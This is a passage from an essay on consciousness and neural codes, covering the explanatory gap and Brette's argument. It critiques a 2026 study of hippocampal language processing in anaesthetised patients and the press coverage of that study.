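So far "thought" has meant things like recognising, remembering and inferring. There is also what it is like to see red or feel pain, and in 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine argued that explanations in terms of parts leave a gap here. Physics identifies the heat of a gas with the motion of its molecules. That leaves nothing important unexplained, because people use "heat" to mean something that warms hands and boils water, and molecular motion accounts for all of that. If pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, the firing could account for why people pull their hands away and cry out, but it would still be unclear why it hurts. Similarly, the three cone types explain which lights look alike, but not why any of them looks the way it does.

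Levine argued that identifying pain with a brain process doesn't make it intelligible in the way that physics makes heat intelligible, but he didn't conclude that pain is non-physical. Some philosophers think this explanatory gap comes from having two different ways of thinking about one thing. Dennett thought that once science has explained everything people do and say about their pain, there is nothing more to explain. Whoever is right, the gap is no reason to prefer one kind of neural code over another, because it applies to explanations in terms of populations, trajectories or whole mechanisms as much as to those in terms of single neurons.

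Brette argues that experience, at least, can't be a code that the brain holds at a given moment. In the television series *Bewitched*, the witch Samantha twitches her nose and everyone else freezes, then carries on without noticing. If experience depended only on the current state of the brain, the characters would keep having the same experience while frozen, which Brette finds implausible. The example is weaker than it looks because the characters' memories froze too, so they would notice nothing afterwards whether or not they had been experiencing something.

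The same problem affects an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia* reports that Sameer Sheth, Benjamin Hayden and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine recorded from seven people under general anaesthesia for epilepsy surgery. The surgeons placed thin probes in the hippocampus that could record hundreds of neurons at once. Some patients heard a repeated tone with an occasional odd one. The neurons came to respond differently to the odd tones. This difference could not be decoded in the first few minutes, but it grew over ten minutes. Other patients heard a storytelling podcast. Some neurons fired more for nouns and others for verbs. The firing also reflected meaning, so that the response to "cat" was closer to the response to "dog" than to "pen", and it carried information about the next word. None of the patients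 remembered what they had heard.

In Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain*, Hayden calls this kind of prediction "something we associate with being awake and attentive". But neighbouring words tend to share a topic, so a neuron that fires more during talk of food will carry information about the next word without predicting it. The test is whether the firing carries information about the next word beyond what the preceding words provide. The response to the odd tone also has a simpler possible explanation, since neurons often respond less and less to a repeated sound, which would make a different one stand out.

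If the patients were unconscious, the study shows that the hippocampus can carry information about word meaning without any awareness of the words. According to Scientific American, language processing there looked much the same as when people are awake. If that is right, a complete dictionary of these neurons would have much the same entries for someone following a story and for someone under propofol, the main drug in the study. The difference between the two people must then depend on something not in the dictionary, which weakens the hope that finding the codes will by itself explain conscious thought.

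Nautilus' *Your brain can learn things when you're unconscious* goes further and says that the result defies the most prominent theories of consciousness. That looks too strong for at least one of them, global workspace theory. In that theory, information becomes conscious when it spreads widely through the brain, but plenty of unconscious processing can happen in particular areas, and the study recorded from only one area.

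The study also doesn't show that the patients had no experience. Anaesthetics such as propofol impair memory, and the operation removes part of the temporal lobe, so forgetting is weak evidence that they experienced nothing. In other studies, some patients under general anaesthesia have squeezed an experimenter's hand on request and later remembered nothing of it. Sheth cautions that the findings come from one anaesthetic regimen, and the team thinks it is too early to extend them to other drugs, sleep or coma.

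It is also unclear whether the activity represented anything, if representation requires use. A decoder could extract the meaning of the words, but the patients couldn't act on them, so the study can't show whether the rest of the brain used the information. Janna Helfrich, an anaesthesiologist who was not involved, told Scientific American that some patients recognise words from their operation at rates above chance, without remembering having heard them. Researchers could therefore test for use by playing a list of words to anaesthetised patients whose surgery leaves the hippocampus intact, then asking them after they wake up to choose between those words and new ones. If patients did better on the words that had driven their hippocampal neurons most strongly, that would be evidence that the brain had used the information, even if they didn't remember hearing the words.
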